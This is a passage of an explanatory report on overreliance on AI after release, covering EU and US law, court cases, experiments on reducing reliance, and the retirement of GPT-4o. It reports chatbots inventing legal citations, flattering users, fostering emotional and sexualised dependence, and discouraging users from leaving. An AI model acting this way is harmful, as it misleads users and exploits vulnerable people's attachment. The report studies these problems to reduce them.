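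The start date of Article 72 is less clear than the others. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it requires developers to check their systems against Chapter III requirements that don't apply yet, so they have little to check for now. The Omnibus also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring with guidance due from the Commission by 2 September 2027.

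Under the European Union's Omnibus, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, its developer can keep selling new copies that are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private clinic could keep using detection software from 2027, unchanged, for years without being subject to the duties in Article 26.

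A deployer can also take over the developer's duties. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the company becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must then help the company, for example by explaining known failures. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which leaves that work to the company.

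The duty to promote AI literacy is broader because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Developers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, but not to guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus's recitals cite the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. A law firm that offers its staff a short course on citations invented by AI would probably comply, even if some employees learned nothing.

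Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts people from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal, so someone who uses a companion app at home has none of these duties.

### Liability for software after sale

The AI Act provides for fines, but an injured person usually wants compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the rules on product liability, lets people claim it from the manufacturer of a defective product, including software. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

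The Directive will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so in October 2026 it doesn't yet cover any. The original text had "after 9 December", but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date, so coverage starts on 9 December.

Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, explains that the Directive limits a manufacturer's defences when a defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as this was still within the manufacturer's control after the sale. Control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through another company. A developer that can change a chatbot every week will therefore find it hard to argue that its responsibility ended at release. It also can't exclude its liability by contract, including through its terms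 of use.

This is an important answer to the argument from a warning, but it covers only some kinds of overreliance. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a law firm couldn't use it to recover a fine. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A man whose dependence on an app led to diagnosed depression might have a claim, but one who had merely stopped seeing his friends probably wouldn't. If doctors lose skill while using detection software that works well, it would also be hard to show that this makes the software defective. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

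### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with emotional dependence more directly. It applies to operators that make companion chatbots available to people in the state. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they aren't. The operator must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

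New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders to users that they aren't talking to a person and a procedure for handling signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces it.

Both laws place the duties on the company, not the user. They rely heavily on notices, which are a weak defence against mindless anthropomorphism. A reminder to take a break may do more good, since it interrupts the conversation. Neither law specifically prohibits a companion app from making users feel guilty when they try to leave.

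Another California law, AB 316, is relevant to Matthias's argument. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

### A deployer, a user and a developer in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer responsible for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the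 chatbot accurate.

The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Because Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, the case also offers little guidance on how a court would treat a customer who had seen a clear warning.

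The best-known case involving lawyers is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which the brief with six invented cases was filed. One of the lawyers told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make cases up. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI tools but stressed their duty to ensure their filings are accurate. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they stood by the cases after the other side and the court questioned them. The penalty was therefore for more than overreliance, since by then the lawyers had good reason to check the cases.

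Not knowing that AI can invent material is a much weaker excuse now. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It had more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, and some courts only issued a warning, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were punished.

Developers have faced serious allegations, but courts have made fewer findings against them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that the company had designed the app in a way that made this likely. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, including that the app was a defective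 product. The judge wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

In a ruling of this kind, the court assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a claim. The ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the evidence was never tested at trial. The case still made it easier for other families to argue that a chatbot is a product, though courts elsewhere can disagree.

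Developers' responsibility is often harder to prove, so these outcomes don't show that deployers and users are usually to blame and developers are not. It is easy to prove that a lawyer signed a filing or what appeared on an airline's website, but much harder to establish how a design affected one person over many months. Companies can also settle before a court examines their internal documents.

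### What "post-deployment" implies about blame

The post-deployment label implies that people other than the developer's staff were using the system, so a deployer or user may have had a chance to prevent the harm. The label can also support an excuse for the developer, since it would be unfair to blame them for not foreseeing a loss of skill that took months to appear. That excuse weakens once hospitals start to report a decline in skill.

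Classifying a harm as post-deployment doesn't mean that whoever acted last is to blame. Garcia's complaint was about an event after deployment, but many of the decisions she objected to were about design. Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot on any day before Moffatt used it. In *Mata*, the judge fined the lawyers who had signed and defended the brief. OpenAI wasn't a party, so the fine didn't settle whether it should have done more to stop ChatGPT from inventing the citations.

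## Reducing overreliance after release

Developers, deployers and users can each reduce overreliance in different ways. In *Mata*, the judge imposed a fine after the brief was filed. Before then, OpenAI could have made ChatGPT express doubt about its citations, the law firm could have required someone to look up every case, and the lawyers could have looked them up without being required to. Researchers have mostly tested whether a remedy makes people accept fewer wrong answers in a short online task. They know much less about how to prevent skill loss or emotional dependence.

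### Changing the system

A developer can train a model to say when it is unsure, which should prompt users to doubt answers they would otherwise trust for their fluency. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional LLM-based search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

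These results are difficult for developers to apply because the wording that worked best makes the chatbot sound like a person with doubts, and human-like language is one of the traits that encourage overreliance.

The exact phrasing of an answer also strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the expression of doubt clearly put most people off, which helps only if the answer is wrong, so a chatbot that hedged everything would replace overreliance with underreliance.

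An LLM needs to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues say that developers still struggle to compute how certain it should be. Training can make the problem worse, because human raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not the answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest penalizing unwarranted certainty in the training rewards.

Another approach is to have the system explain its answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking easier. They asked 340 people to find the correct exit from mazes, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, this route went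 through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide) but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right...") and overrelied more than those who saw it highlighted. The written route seemed no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers made the mistakes more obvious, for example by turning the route blue once it had crossed a wall, and overreliance fell further.

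However, every wrong explanation in these experiments contained a visible flaw. A chatbot can give a coherent argument for a false answer, as the one in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did. Kim, Vaughan, Liao and their co-authors (2025) studied LLM explanations in a think-aloud study with 16 people and then an experiment with 308. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the maze results fairly well, because users can check a source or notice a contradiction, whereas a fluent explanation may only make the answer more convincing.

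In a 2025 study, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested other ways of adjusting reliance on LLMs: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and advice that left the final answer implicit. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images. The measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also became less willing to follow good advice.

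To reduce emotional dependence, developers can make a chatbot less flattering and less like a person. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest removing visual cues such as typing indicators, which imply that someone is at the other end. The evidence that flattery and clingy goodbyes influence people is stronger than the evidence that removing them helps people who are already dependent. A company that removes them can also lose users, since the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.

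In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Users can dismiss a reminder with a click, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether people took the breaks.

OpenAI also monitors conversations for signs of dependence. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported improvements in an updated version of GPT-5:

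| OpenAI's self-reported measure of emotional reliance | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Replies in ordinary use that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines | About 80% fewer |
| Compliance in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded by software | 97%, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Undesired replies in difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | 42% fewer than GPT-4o |

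OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and built the software that graded most of them, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement can greatly alter figures for such rare conversations. It also measured improvement by what ChatGPT writes rather than by what users do. A reply that encourages a lonely man to ring a friend counts as a success even if he keeps talking to ChatGPT instead. OpenAI would have to track users over time to find out whether the change made them less dependent.

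### Changing the work

Deployers can limit the tasks for which staff use AI. A law firm might allow a chatbot to draft paragraphs but not to find cases. This is the most direct remedy for unsafe use, and it doesn't require anyone to stay vigilant. However, deployers lose whatever help the system would have provided with the restricted tasks, and staff may get around the rule by using their own accounts.

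When staff use AI, a deployer can make them think before they see its advice, using measures that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of these measures with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

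The ordinary designs showed people the suggestion immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. The forcing designs made them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the correct ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
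| Followed the AI's whole suggestion | n/a | 30% | 26% (not significant) |

Forcing clearly helped, but people who used it still spotted the right ingredient on these questions much less often than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to perform worst with the designs they liked and trusted most when the AI's advice was wrong, so a company that chooses an interface based on users' preferences may choose the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues were also concerned that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy hard thinking. Among those people, acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But declines of 20 and 13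 points aren't very different, and each group contained only about half the sample.

A 2026 experiment on AI-assisted writing compared cognitive forcing functions for execution plans and suggests that their effect depends on the kind of thinking they prompt. Asking people to examine the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance the most, although people considered "what if" questions more helpful.

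Making an independent judgment first might also protect skills, because a doctor who examines a scan before seeing the software's reading still gets some practice. This is plausible, but a 15-minute experiment with photographs of food can't show it.

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt, and a lecture on AI's limitations is probably its weakest form. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rejected wrong answers about twice as often when they received feedback and pay for accuracy. But practice with feedback isn't enough by itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave everyone such practice before the main task, and people still followed the AI to the wrong exits of mazes, especially the hardest ones.

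A deployer can check whether these measures work by auditing accepted errors, for example by planting known mistakes among the real outputs and counting how many get through. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. A hospital would have to intercept each planted error before it affected a patient. It would also need a fair number of them, because if staff accept 8 of 20, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

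The audits should continue after the first month, because people get used to interruptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been justified, but a clinician who dismisses dozens of alerts a day can easily dismiss one that matters. The experiments on uncertainty phrases, explanations and forcing functions were all short, so they can't show whether people would still pay attention after a year.

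### When friction is worth it

Friction is anything that slows users down before they accept an answer. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but overall scores were almost the same with and without it. This suggests that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the loss on those questions at about five percentage points, though it could be due to chance.

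Such a trade-off could arise in the earlier example of a user who answers 100 questions if added friction made the user more suspicious of all the AI's answers.

| | No friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Overreliance rate | 75% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Right final answers | 81 | 80 |

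Friction nearly halves the overreliance rate, but it prevents seven errors and causes eight, so the user ends up with one fewer right answer. This happens because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *C* be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, *D* the cost of rejecting a right one, and *T* the cost of the extra time spent on all 100 questions. Friction is worth it if

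7*C* > 8*D* + *T*

If we ignore the extra time it takes, friction is worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. But the extra time can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose an accepted mistake takes ten minutes to repair and a wrongly rejected answer takes one. Friction then reduces the time spent on errors from 154 minutes to 92, saving 62 minutes. If the friction is a 30-second wait on each question, the waiting takes 50 minutes and the net saving is only 12.

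Friction is easily worthwhile for a court brief, because a lawyer who rejects a genuine citation loses a few minutes finding another, while one who accepts an invented citation may be fined. Friction can do more harm than good with software that detects growths in the bowel. If dismissing a correct alert is ten times as harmful as accepting a false one, friction raises the total harm from errors from 55 units to 128, because the doctor dismisses eight more correct alerts.

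Friction also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI is right on 95 questions and the user's rates stay the same, friction prevents fewer than two accepted mistakes on average and causes more than nine wrong rejections. Even without counting the extra time, friction would then be justified only if accepting a mistake were over five times as harmful as rejecting a right answer.

A better approach is to slow people down only where mistakes are likely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they should substantially improve the decision. Suppose the system in the example added friction to only 30 answers, which included 15 of its 20 mistakes. With the same rates as before, the user would have about 85 right answers, compared with 81 without friction and 80 with friction everywhere. The waiting would take 15 minutes instead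 of 50. But the system would have to identify which of its answers are doubtful, and the difficulty of doing so also limits uncertainty phrases.

### Checking and practising

Users can apply some of these remedies themselves. They can write down their own answer before opening a chatbot, or ask it for sources and read them. Checking is most useful when it is much quicker than doing the task, as with a legal citation.

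People have to keep using a skill to retain it. A student can ask for a hint instead of the answer. Students who did so in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment kept up with the control group, though they had chosen to work that way rather than being assigned to. A professional usually needs the employer's cooperation. A doctor, for example, can't decide alone to turn off the hospital's software one day a week. Aviation has faced this problem for longer, and in 2013 the American regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often when conditions allowed. This is a reasonable model for hospitals, but it doesn't establish how many unaided examinations a doctor needs to stay competent.

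A user who worries about emotional dependence can take a break from the chatbot. Taking a break slightly reduced loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, but few of their volunteers used AI mainly for company. Someone who relies on a companion app to get through the night may need other support before stopping.

### What large companies disclose

Companies could be using many of these remedies without telling anyone. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues studied what large companies say publicly about AI risks. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from each company, from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 more chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. A language model then searched the documents for passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and a person checked the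 result for every company and risk.

| Group | Share acknowledging overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) |
|---|---|
| 100 largest companies | 6% |
| 1,000 largest companies (estimate) | 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%) |
| Developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest | 23% (3 of 13) |
| Deployers of AI among the 100 largest | 6% |

By comparison, 41% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination and 16% acknowledged false or misleading information. The 1.5% estimate for the 1,000 largest companies is fragile because it rests on seven companies, six from the top 100 and one from the random sample. Each company in the sample represents nine companies of similar rank, including itself.

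Saeri and colleagues reproduce statements on overreliance from five companies. Microsoft warns that a doctor might accept an incorrect output, and Salesforce mentions automation bias. L'Oréal promises not to rely too much on algorithmic decisions without safeguards. Palantir argues that a person who has been inactive for a long time in a self-driving car can make an emergency worse by taking over, a point similar to Elish's about operators. Only SAP directly addresses attachment, with a policy that developers must not build AI systems that encourage users' "affection and/or empathy". None of the five statements mentions skill loss.

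The study measures what companies acknowledge, but a company can protect its users without publishing anything, or fail to follow the policy it publishes. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange. The researchers also excluded documents about individual models. They emailed the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. A company may promise "human oversight", for example, without considering that the overseer might accept all of the system's output. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies link each measure to a risk. For overreliance, publishing their audit results, such as how many planted errors their staff accepted, would be even more useful.

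### Retiring a system people depend on

A developer can end people's reliance on a harmful system by withdrawing it, but this can hurt the people who depend on it most. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu with almost no warning. Some users complained that the change had disrupted their work, and others described losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and Sam Altman acknowledged that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

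Huiqian Lai later analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. People also objected strongly to having no choice. The posts can't show how common these feelings were among users, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to join a campaign. People can also be upset about losing a choice without being dependent on the product, as when a company discontinues a favourite shampoo.

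Still, many users didn't want a replacement that was supposed to be more capable, as one would expect if they were attached to a particular companion.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the problem because free users had already lost access, so the share among people who could still choose GPT-4o was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people, and those who remained may have been the most attached to the model.

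OpenAI had good reasons to retire GPT-4o eventually. The model was involved in the *Raine* lawsuit, and the warmth that some users missed is hard to separate from the flattery that made it risky. Keeping it available would also have let more people become attached. Making a model colder instead of retiring it may upset attached users too. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users complained that their companions had become different people.

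A developer could first close an old model to new users so that no new users become dependent on it. It could then give existing users several months' notice before withdrawing the model, let them save their conversations, and direct those in distress to human help. It could also compare a gradual change in the model's manner with a sudden one, and ask users about their sleep, mood and social contact before and after. If the model is encouraging people to harm themselves, however, the developer can't wait months to withdraw it, and should have human help ready on the day of withdrawal.
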